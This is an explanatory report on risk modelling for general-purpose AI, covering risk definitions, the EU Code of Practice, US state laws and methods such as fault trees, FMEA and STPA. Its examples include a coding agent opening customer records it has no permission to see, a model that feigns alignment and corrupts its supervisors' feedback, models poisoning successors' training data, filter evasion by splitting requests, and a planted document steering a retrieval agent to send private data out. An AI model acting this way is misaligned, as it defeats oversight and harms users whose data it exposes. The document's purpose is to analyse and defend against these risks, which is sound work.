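# Risk models for general-purpose AI: from risk sources through causal scenarios to harm estimates and mitigations

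## What a risk model is and what goes into it

A risk model for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured account of how features of the system and its surroundings could lead, step by step, to harm, with estimates of the harm's likelihood and severity. Developers and regulators have begun to want such accounts for general-purpose AI, meaning large models, like those behind chatbots and coding agents, that can do many kinds of work. They are mostly concerned with large harms, such as cyber attacks on hospitals or power grids, biological weapons, the manipulation of whole populations, and people losing the ability to direct an AI system or shut it down.

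Risk modeling was used in other fields before it was applied to AI. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them into an estimate for the whole accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, takes that study as a model but finds no consensus yet on good practice for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can do that for an AI system that works in open-ended settings on whatever tasks its users give it.

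### Risk as a set of scenarios

Even specialists have struggled to define "risk". Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the new Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the term. After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it.

Recent work on AI mostly goes back to the definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed. To ask about the risk of some course of action, they argued, is to ask three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

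R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Many people shorten this to "probability times consequence", but Kaplan and Garrick objected to the shortcut. To see why, suppose there are three mutually exclusive scenarios: a 10% chance of losing €1 million, a 1% chance of losing €100 million and a 0.1% chance of losing €10 billion. Multiplying and adding gives an expected loss of €11.1 million. The rarest scenario accounts for €10 million of that, but a reader can't tell this from the total, which would be the same for a certain loss of €11.1 million. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more. In this example, the probability is 11.1% for at least €1 million, 1.1% for at least €100 million and 0.1% for at least €10 billion.

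The analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, and a single curve doesn't show this. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition therefore replaces each probability with a spread of possible frequencies, which turns the curve into a family of curves. An analyst can then claim, for instance, 90% confidence that losses above some level occur no more often than once in fifty years. For AI, where most scenarios have little or no history, the width of that spread is often the most informative part of the result.

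Critics can always object that a list of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added an "other" category for scenarios the analyst has not thought of. The analyst estimates its probability from evidence, as with any other scenario, and the main evidence is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This works tolerably for a type of plant that has operated for decades, but much less well for an AI model a few weeks old, because a short period without such an event rules out very little.

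Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, which they defined as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They wrote this as a rough equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, and concluded that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

### Four kinds of risk source

Kaplan and Garrick's "hazard" corresponds closely to what European rules for AI call a risk source: a factor that, alone or with others, could give rise to a risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It is voluntary and was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code covers "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale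 risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. An appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances and other" items as sources of this risk, and none of the lists is meant to be complete.

A capability is what a model can do when someone draws out its full performance. Examples include offensive cyber skills, planning over long periods and recognising tests. A model with offensive cyber skills could, for example, read a web server's source code and find a flaw that would let an outsider take control.

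A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The list includes a tendency to make up facts, discriminatory bias, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties. For example, a coding agent assigned to fix a billing fault might open customer records it has no permission to see, because that is the quickest route. A test of skill would miss this problem, since the agent is able to do the job properly.

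Affordances are the tools, computing power and autonomy that a model's setting gives it. For example, the company might give that same coding agent a password to the live payment server and let it run overnight with nobody approving its actions. Contextual factors are features of the world around the model, such as how many people would misuse it and how motivated they are, or whether all the hospitals in a region run old, unpatched software.

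Samwald and colleagues put affordances and context in a single list. Separating them seems better, because a developer can withdraw a tool or narrow a release but cannot patch a hospital's computers. A few entries fit neither category well. For example, how easily an attacker can remove a model's guardrails is a property of the model.

The words "alone or with others" matter in practice because an assessor who asks only whether each entry on the lists is dangerous by itself could miss a dangerous combination. A model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but runs on an isolated machine, can damage only that machine. A model with free access to the internet but no such skill is an ordinary browsing assistant. A model with both the skill and the access can break into other people's computers.

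### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

Knowing that a model solves 80% of the exercises in a set of hacking tasks doesn't answer Kaplan and Garrick's three questions: what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Jackson and colleagues argue that risks in this field arise from how the model's capabilities, attackers' behaviour and the vulnerability of real systems interact. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood.

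The same score can go with very different levels of risk. A developer might offer the 80% model to fifty vetted security firms or let anyone download it, and attackers might already have better tools or none at all. A developer who looks only at the score can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. The score alone also can't show whether the planned safeguards are in proportion to the threat, which is what the developer most needs to know.

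Developers still rely on capability tests, for two decent reasons. They can run the tests before release, when there is no record of use, and a low score can be quite informative. If skilled testers try hard to get a model to perform a step that every route to a given harm requires, and the model cannot do it, then the model adds little to that harm, however many people want to cause it. A high score is much less informative because the route remains possible, and developers still need the rest of the risk model to establish how often anyone would take it and what would follow.

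### Scenario building and risk estimation

Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building sets out the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

On their account, a well-formed scenario names the initiating hazard or threat, the conditions that must already hold, the intervening events in causal order, the points at which a barrier could succeed or fail, and the final harm. For example, a criminal group might get access to a capable model when a hospital has left a flaw unfixed in its remote-login server. The group uses the model to find the flaw, break in and spread through the network. The hospital's monitoring may or may not detect the intruders, and its backups may or may not work. If both defences fail, wards close for a week. Analysts can draw such chains using several formal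 methods, including fault trees.

The estimates can be numbers, ranges or plain categories such as "moderate". Touzet and colleagues favour numbers where possible, mainly because numbers make scenarios easier to compare and to check against later evidence. They do not claim that numbers are more accurate, and warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

Decision-makers need estimates to prioritize among scenarios. Without them, a team can describe forty plausible ways a model might contribute to a disaster and still not know which three deserve its attention.

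The opposite failure, estimating risk without a scenario, is less obvious. Analysts who do this tend to put numbers on whatever already has a test, and Touzet and colleagues find that most public attempts to quantify AI risk have done so. Analysts may also combine the numbers wrongly. One of the paper's examples is an AI model that detects phishing, the fraudulent messages attackers use to steal passwords. An analyst who treats phishing attempts as independent, each with the same odds of success, will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach, because attackers learn from their failures and adjust the next attempt. To see that dependence, the analyst needs a scenario that describes how the attack unfolds.

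Samwald and colleagues use "risk modelling" only for the pathways and treat estimation as a separate step that follows. Touzet and colleagues use the term more broadly and include both in a risk model.

Touzet and colleagues reserve the term "threat modelling" for risk modelling in which an adversary, such as a ransomware gang or a terrorist group, means to cause the harm. The coding agent that opened private records had no such adversary behind it, so its case belongs in a risk model but not a threat model. Samwald and colleagues note that many people use the two terms interchangeably, but they chose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

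### Baseline, marginal and residual risk

Criminals attacked hospitals before language models existed, so anyone modeling AI risk has to specify which levels of risk they are comparing. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system in question. Marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the baseline. Residual risk is the risk that remains once mitigations are in place.

The table below works through an invented case. Jackson and colleagues report that modellers of AI-enabled cyber attacks look for AI's effect on four things: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage. Every successful attack in this example costs €500,000, to keep the calculation short.

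| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI system | 100 | 10 | 2% | 20 | €10 million |
| With it, no mitigations | 120 | 15 | 3% | 54 | €27 million |
| With it, mitigations in place | 110 | 12 | 2.5% | 33 | €16.5 million |

The baseline is €10 million. Without mitigations, the marginal risk is €17 million. Part of it comes from uplift, which is the change in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale from using the system. The mitigations reduce the total to a residual risk of €16.5 million, of which €6.5 million is marginal. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, but they would give very different impressions. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to compare the risk with mitigations in place against the risk with the model "fully elicited", which roughly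 corresponds to comparing the third row with the second.

The rows alone don't determine whether the system should go ahead. Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk can be acceptable only when considered together with the benefits that come with it and the cost of the alternatives.

Baselines are harder to define than the table suggests. A baseline "without the AI system in question" still includes every other AI system, so if rivals already sell something similar, each new release can show a small marginal risk while total risk keeps rising. Jackson and colleagues also expect that records of attacks carried out without AI will become scarce as criminals come to use AI routinely in ways that are hard to see, and that estimating uplift may then require trials with recruited participants.

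### Which evidence fills which part

Modellers use causal analysis to set out the steps in each scenario, their order and the points where a defence might hold. They use structured expert judgement to estimate probabilities for steps whose frequency nobody has been able to measure. Capability tests, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI, inform estimates of what a model can do and how much uplift it gives. Behavioural tests inform estimates of a model's propensities, so they matter most in scenarios where people lose control of a system. Incident records and data on deployed use help modellers estimate the baseline and contextual factors such as the number of attackers, and compare past estimates with what happened. Tests of mitigations show how far a safeguard lowers the chance of a particular step, which is the difference between the second and third rows of the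 table. Developers' risk reports combine all this, sometimes as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Jackson and colleagues sort the underlying data into experimental, historical and expert, and find weaknesses in all three. Benchmarks are better evidence that a capability exists than of how often anyone will use it or with what result. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts struggle to give informed answers if they have neither tests nor incidents to calibrate on.

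## What laws and codes require of a risk model

Until recently, developers of general-purpose AI decided for themselves whether to turn such evidence into a risk model. The EU's AI Act now requires those who put the most advanced models on the European market to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but gives little detail on how. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, sets out a procedure. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

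The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The developer of such a model must comply with the Act but can choose whether to sign the Code. CSET says regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, which makes signing attractive. But Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

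### From a list of risks to an estimate

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. The developer needs a framework, a standing document that sets out how it assesses risk and how much risk it will accept, at least two weeks before the release. It then begins its assessment of this model with a list of risks (Measure 2.1).

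Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer who thinks of its model as a coding tool still has to consider whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The developer then adds any other systemic risks that could arise from the model's capabilities, propensities and setting. These requirements were broader than company practice at the time. Henry Papadatos noted in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and Meta's did not address loss of control.

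For each risk, the developer writes scenarios (Measure 2.2). One for cyber offence could be the hospital attack described earlier, in which a criminal group uses the model to break in through an unpatched server. The Code of Practice requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios in an "appropriate" level of detail, so the developer largely decides whether to write out every causal step or a short paragraph.

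That choice affects the later tests, because Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good as the scenario's attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. If the criminal group could retrain the model on old attack code and connect it to network scanning tools, the testers have to do both too. If the scenario mentions only "malicious actors", the testers can't tell what they have to match.

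The developer also gathers information that doesn't depend on the model (Measure 3.1), such as incident records, expert interviews and the capabilities of rival products. For the hospital scenario, this might show how many hospitals run unpatched servers and how often criminals already get in. The developer must use this information when designing the model evaluations (Measure 3.2). These range from question sets to trials with people, and must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

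The developer uses scenarios, background information and test results to model the risk, specifying the pathways by which the harm could come about (Measure 3.3), and then estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). Samwald and colleagues allow these steps to overlap and repeat. If the modelling shows that the hospital attack depends on moving through the network unnoticed, and nobody has tested whether the AI model can do that, the developer should go back and test it.

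The weakest part of the procedure is probably the connection between modelling and estimation. The developer must "take into account" the modelling when estimating the risk but does not have to put a probability on any step of the pathway. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages and euros. A developer could therefore draw a careful diagram of the hospital attack and label the whole risk "moderate" without showing how the label follows from the diagram.

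Papadatos still regards the requirement as a major advance. When he wrote, companies typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. Even a one-word estimate of probability and severity goes further, and an outsider can ask the developer to defend it.

### From the estimate to a decision

The developer next compares its findings with the acceptance criteria already set out in its framework (Measure 4.1). For the four specified risks, these criteria must include risk tiers, which the developer defines mainly by what a model can do. The developer also leaves a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, testers failed to draw out all its capabilities, or attackers get round the mitigations. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add mitigations and repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps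 (Measure 4.2).

Companies set the criteria themselves. CSET sees some protection in having them set the criteria in advance, because they then cannot quietly change them as a launch date approaches. A company can still change its criteria openly by revising its framework, but the Code requires it to record what changed and why and to send the new version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules.

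Before release, the developer writes up the assessment in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must contain the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, the evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3). Random selection is a useful check because a developer choosing its own examples could show only those in which the model did nothing alarming.

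The report must also justify the decision to go ahead and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). In the hospital case, the developer might have judged the risk acceptable partly because the model could not move through a network without help. The developer should then state this in the report, and has to update the report if monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) shows users getting the model to move through a network unaided with a new tool. For its most capable models, a developer generally has to send an update every six months even if nothing has gone wrong.

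As part of monitoring, the developer gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. A model is exempt if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Among other things, its benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, and its scenarios must not be materially different. The model in this example is much better at finding flaws than any earlier model, so the developer could hardly claim the exemption for cyber offence.

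### Tests of mitigations, and the comparison with the elicited model

Suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks requests for attack code. Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations of how effective such safety mitigations are, including under attack. The developer has to take three things into account:

- how far the mitigation works as planned, for example the share of harmful requests the filter blocks in ordinary use;
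- how far people have circumvented, disabled or subverted it, or could do so, for example by splitting one harmful request into several innocent-looking ones;
- the probability that its effectiveness will change, for example because someone publishes a reliable way round it.

The last item is easy to neglect because many published safeguard results cover only one point in time. A filter that stops 99% of attempts in the week of release may stop far fewer after people have spent three months sharing ways to get around it online.

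The amount of testing depends on how much the developer relies on the mitigation. A light check may be enough if the model would be acceptable without the filter, but the developer has to test the filter much more thoroughly if it is the only reason the model is acceptable. However, Appendix 3.3 sets no pass mark and does not require the developer to identify which step of the scenario the filter interrupts.

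The Model Report must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". Testers elicit a model through better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. This comparison is the closest the Code comes to requiring developers to show what their mitigations achieve.

Qualitative estimates can make the comparison almost useless. In the previous section's invented example, mitigations cut the expected yearly loss from €27 million to €16.5 million. If "high" covers €10 million to €100 million, both figures are "high" and the mitigations appear to do nothing. If "high" starts at €20 million instead, the same mitigations lower the risk by one level. A developer can avoid this problem by reporting ranges, but the Code does not require it.

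The comparison also leaves out the baseline. Samwald and colleagues describe cyber offence partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", which nobody can judge without knowing how high they were before. A careful developer would report the baseline as well as the two levels the Code explicitly asks for.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The second draft of the Code came out on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, followed in March, after 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The final text of July 2025 is stricter than the third draft on some points and looser on others.

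| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | At least one for each risk, with pathways to harm and risk sources | An "appropriate" number and level of detail |
| Risk modelling | One suggested way to develop scenarios | Mandatory, with state-of-the-art methods |
| Estimates | In numbers where possible and appropriate | Numbers, categories or a mix, with no stated preference |
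| Risk indicators | Best efforts to give quantitative indicators for the main risks | No separate requirement |
| Tiers | "Unacceptable" tiers | At least one tier the model has not reached |

Risk modelling became compulsory in the final text, while the pressure to express its results in numbers eased. The third draft gave, as an example of a possible result, a statement that a model has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses. The final text still permits such a statement but no longer encourages it.

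The change to the tiers is harder to judge. The third draft required a developer's framework to describe when work on a model would not proceed because mitigations could not keep the risk below an unacceptable level, and how the developer would stop the work. The developer also had to explain how it would decide whether a risk was unacceptable without relying on the "unacceptable" tiers.

The drafters gave two partial examples, and "unacceptable" has a different meaning in each. The cyber tier covered models that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at a cost no higher than that of human experts. A developer could build such a model only with strong enough security against theft, and the drafters acknowledged that such security did not yet exist. The loss-of-control tier covered models that sabotage future models by poisoning their training data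 and planting hidden flaws. No developer should let a model reach that tier, whatever its security.

The final text drops the label "unacceptable" from its tiers. It instead requires a developer to define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. An "unacceptable" tier marks a point where the developer has to stop unless protections are ready, whereas an unreached tier marks only the next level up. When a new model reaches that level, the developer has to define another above it. The later discussion of acceptable risk covers whether such tiers can express the risk left after mitigation.

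The final text does require the developer to describe what mitigations each tier would require, justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and hold the model back if the risk is not acceptable. But each company decides which tier, if any, would halt a release. Comparing companies is also difficult, because after the second draft the drafters removed a requirement to define tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale". They said it contradicted the flexibility that companies had to define tiers in different ways.

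METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written templates that show how a company might respond to each version. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which follows the third draft, defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". A model reaches this tier for cyber offence if it can carry out attacks of the sophistication and scale associated with nation states, at a cost similar to or lower than that of human experts. It reaches the tier for biological and chemical risk if its guidance significantly increases the chance that non-experts succeed with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people.

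The template's cyber scenarios include a self-spreading program that causes $10–100 billion in damage and an attack on power grids that leaves major cities without electricity for over a week. These scenarios help explain why the tier is set where it is. METR also suggests benchmarks for detecting when a model reaches the tier, but warns that scores on them don't map clearly to real-world harm.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), updated in August and November for the final text of the Code, uses the plain term "risk tier". In the August version, a model reaches the cyber tier if, with its abilities fully drawn out, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This is much easier to measure than "nation-state sophistication", but it is further from the actual harm, such as an attack on a power grid. Developers who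 follow the final Code will face the same trade-off, because it requires measurable tiers and most of the available measurements are test scores. METR doesn't present either template as its ideal, and it warns in the November version that it doesn't consider that version state of the art.

### "State of the art" without a named method

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" but does not name any. Its glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what developers of such models accept as best. Neither definition helps a team choose between methods such as a fault tree and a table of scenarios.

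The obvious objection is that even the best methods in this field are still undeveloped. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Jan and Charbel (2025) argued that existing methods have severe flaws. They found little public work beyond a few threat models, such as those for AI-assisted phishing and for AI agents that copy themselves without permission, and thought most of it was open to harsh criticism. AI developers lack the established methods and standard units of risk that nuclear engineers and aviation regulators have. A company could therefore use a poor method and truthfully say that nobody had published a better one.

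Jan and Charbel nevertheless see the open wording as an opportunity. If an outside researcher publishes a better model of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, the Code in theory obliges companies to use it. A fixed list of methods would have locked in the practice of 2025. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk likewise argued that a focus on outcomes leaves companies room to find new ways of reaching them. Samwald and colleagues also count an alternative method as an advance in the state of the art if it is at least as safe and more efficient.

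The argument for open wording looks right for a field this young, but it depends on someone deciding which methods are at the forefront. If three groups publish incompatible models of the same attack, a company can choose the one that gives the lowest estimate. The company must keep a written justification for choosing a practice it relies on, and the AI Office can ask to see it, but an official would still need some basis for rejecting it. Jan and Charbel propose workshops and surveys of experts to build agreement, which the AI Office could then enforce. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, the Code's drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to give continuing guidance between reviews.

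### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires less than the EU Code. Its central requirement, in the clause METR quotes, is a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of topics. These include the use of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, the thresholds used to identify dangerous capabilities, and the mitigations applied. Unlike the Code, the statute does not prescribe steps for getting from a scenario to an estimate.

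Unlike the EU rules, SB 53 also covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and Papadatos points out that a model used only for a company's own research falls outside the Code. He considers this a crucial gap for loss of control, since a model that writes its developer's code could do serious damage without any customer using it. METR's November template, the first to draw on SB 53, has a section on risk reports for internal use that the August version lacked.

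New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law sets out anything like the EU Code's steps of scenarios, modelling and estimation, so a company that had followed the Code would already have most of the material for the state frameworks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Papadatos doubted that such fines would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn, and a forced withdrawal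 from the European market might worry them more.

Much depends on the AI Office's staff, who have to judge whether a risk model is good enough. The drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. With hundreds of Model Reports to read, the office would have little time to check whether a rating of "moderate" follows from the scenario.

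Companies send full Model Reports to the AI Office but have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, with sensitive material removed. CSET criticised this limit for reducing public scrutiny. The limit also weakens the case for leaving the meaning of "state of the art" open, because researchers cannot easily improve on a company's risk model if they have seen only a high-level description of its results.

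## How the chain from a risk source to harm is drawn

The Code of Practice calls for pathways to harm but does not specify how developers should draw them. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry have used several methods for decades, and most of the recent work on AI adapts them. An analyst can work backward from a harm to its causes or forward from a cause. An analyst can also begin by mapping who or what controls the system and trace the chain of events later.

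### An extortion scenario in words

The methods are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose criminal groups use a general-purpose model to extort money from companies.

All four kinds of risk source contribute. The model's capabilities include finding weaknesses in software and writing fluent messages in many languages. Its most important propensity is to help with requests that a user presents as legitimate security work. Its affordances include tools for running code and a setting in which one person can run many sessions at once. The contextual factors are how many such groups exist, how well companies protect their networks and how often victims pay.

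The initiating event is that a group with access to the model begins an attempt against a particular company. Three steps follow:

- **Initial access:** the group gets a foothold, such as control of one employee's account.
- **Movement inside the network:** the group reaches systems the company cannot work without, or data it cannot afford to see published.
- **Completed extortion:** the group locks the systems or copies the data, and demands payment.

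The harm is the company's financial loss, including lost business, repairs and any ransom. The last step should count as "completed" once the attacker demands a ransom, so that payment affects only the size of the loss. If the step required payment, the chain would leave out a company that refused to pay and then spent a month rebuilding its network.

| Point on the chain | Barriers that could sit there |
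|---|---|
| Before the attempt | Identity checks on the model's customers, protection of the model against theft |
| Any step where the group asks the model for help | Refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring of accounts |
| Initial access | Software updates, stronger login checks, staff who report suspicious messages |
| Movement inside the network | Separated networks, limited account permissions, monitoring for intruders |
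| Completed extortion | Alerts on large data transfers, backups kept offline |
| After the demand | Practised recovery plans, police action to freeze payments |

The second row contains most of what a developer can do once it has released a model. A filter can act at all three steps, but a trick that gets past it at the first step will probably work at the other two, so these are not three independent barriers. Refusals and filters remove only the model's help, and a group can carry on with its own skills. Offline backups limit the loss whether or not the attackers used AI.

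### Fault trees, event trees and bow ties

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the harm at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with logical gates. Causes under an AND gate must all occur to produce the event above them, while any one cause under an OR gate is enough.

In the extortion case, the three steps sit under an AND gate because the group needs all of them. Under initial access, an OR gate joins two routes, a stolen login and an unpatched flaw. Under completed extortion, another OR gate joins locked systems and copied data. From this tree the analyst can read off the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm. There are four:

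- stolen login, movement, locked systems;
- stolen login, movement, copied data;
- unpatched flaw, movement, locked systems;
- unpatched flaw, movement, copied data.

Movement inside the network appears in all four cut sets, so a barrier that reliably stopped it would close every route in the tree, while perfect patching would close only two. Analysts can use this result to decide what to defend and what to estimate first, even before they have numbers. But the result depends on how the tree is drawn. In a company where one stolen login opens the most important system directly, there is a shorter cut set that doesn't include movement.

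*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds a CHOICE gate for attackers who can take only one of several routes. A group might be able to copy data out through a hidden network channel or a bribed employee, but using both would raise the risk of exposure. A second route raises the group's chance of success under an OR gate, because the group can try both, but under a CHOICE gate it helps only if it is the better route and the group picks it.

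An event tree runs forward from the initiating event and splits at each barrier according to whether the barrier works. In the extortion case, the login checks may stop the group at once. If they fail, monitoring may catch it inside the network. If monitoring fails too, the backups may or may not work. The branches end in a failed attempt, an intrusion that the company cleans up, a few days of disruption, or weeks of closure. Each ending corresponds to one of Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios, with its own probability and damage.

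Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine the two trees, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to explain why each barrier in it might fail. For example, monitoring might fail because the software raised no alert or because nobody read the alert.

A bow-tie diagram combines both trees. A critical event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive barriers go on the left, and barriers that limit the damage go on the right. In one example from Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The preventive barriers include adversarial testing and limits on computing power, and the barriers on the right include an internationally coordinated shutdown. A bow tie is useful for spotting uneven protection. For example, if a developer has six barriers on the left and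 none on the right, it has no barrier to limit the damage if the critical event happens.

### Failure modes and control loops

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system's components or functions one at a time and records how each could fail, why, and with what effect. Touzet and colleagues apply this to training a model on human ratings. The failure is that the model learns to appear aligned with its developer's aims while pursuing others. The cause is that the training rewards answers that fool the raters, and the effect is that the model later takes harmful actions nobody asked for. An extended version, FMECA, ranks failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. This failure would rank high even if it were unlikely, because it would be catastrophic and, by its nature, very hard to notice.

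FMEA works best when a system has well-defined parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. Analysts can still apply FMEA to what surrounds the model, such as filters, permissions and human review.

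System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst draws the system as control loops, in which controllers give instructions and receive feedback, and then looks for unsafe control actions, such as instructions given at the wrong moment or not given at all. Touzet and colleagues describe a company that releases a chatbot with an automated policy checker and a human team that can overrule it. A user disguises a request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the checker approves it. The team could step in, but its decision arrives too late. An analyst using a fault tree might record this as "the filter failed", but one using STPA also has to explain why the team had too little information or time to correct the mistake.

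### Matching the method to the threat

Fault trees work well for modelling attacks because an attacker has to complete a set of steps, and a defender needs to know which steps are common to several routes. Their weakness is that attackers switch routes when a company blocks one, so the analyst has to redraw the tree, or at least re-estimate its branches, after each new defence.

FMEA and event trees suit accidents. When a coding agent damages a customer database by mistake, no attacker is searching for gaps in the defences, and similar mistakes happen often enough for records to accumulate. The analyst can use FMEA to examine how each of the agent's functions could fail, then use an event tree to trace what happens after each failure.

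STPA looks like the best starting point for a model that acts on its own. The model may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, so it is useful to ask who could have stopped it, what they knew and how quickly they could act. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. With STPA, an analyst can examine the controls around the model without knowing how it works inside. However, STPA produces a list of unsafe actions and the circumstances behind them, which someone still has to turn into events with probabilities. The analyst also has to check where supervisors get their feedback, because a deceptive model can corrupt it if they rely on the model's own account of its work.

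### Searching for hazards one aspect at a time

These methods help once someone has thought of a hazard, but Wisakanto and colleagues focus more on finding hazards. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the Reactor Safety Study, and choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

An assessor works through four categories of "aspect": capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains. Domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology, would count as a capability in this report. Impact domains are the parts of society and nature that could be harmed. Propensities have no category of their own, which is a drawback for anyone studying loss of control. Each category branches down to individual hazards, but the lowest-level entries are only examples. Assessors add their own, drawing on incident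 databases and catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used list of cyber attackers' techniques.

The assessor imagines each aspect at the highest level plausible for this system, holding the others fixed, and considers what new harms become possible. For example, a model with ordinary coding skills might become dangerous if it had unrestricted access to a company's servers. The assessor considers harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. The two can combine if, for example, a system plans very well but misunderstands a safety rule and so carries out an unsafe plan efficiently. Deeper versions of the assessment also cover pairs of aspects, because two aspects that are harmless separately may cause harm together.

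The assessor then writes each hazard out as a pathway with six elements. One of the paper's examples concerns an AI agent that looks up company documents to answer questions:

1. The source aspect is the agent's ability to take in outside documents.
2. The hazard next to it is that someone could plant a document with hidden instructions.
3. The intermediate step is that the agent adds this document to its library.
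4. The "propagation operator", meaning the way the problem spreads, is that the agent retrieves the document during routine work and follows the instructions.
5. The hazard next to the harm is that the agent sends private data to an outsider.
6. The terminal aspect, where the harm lands, is people's privacy and security.

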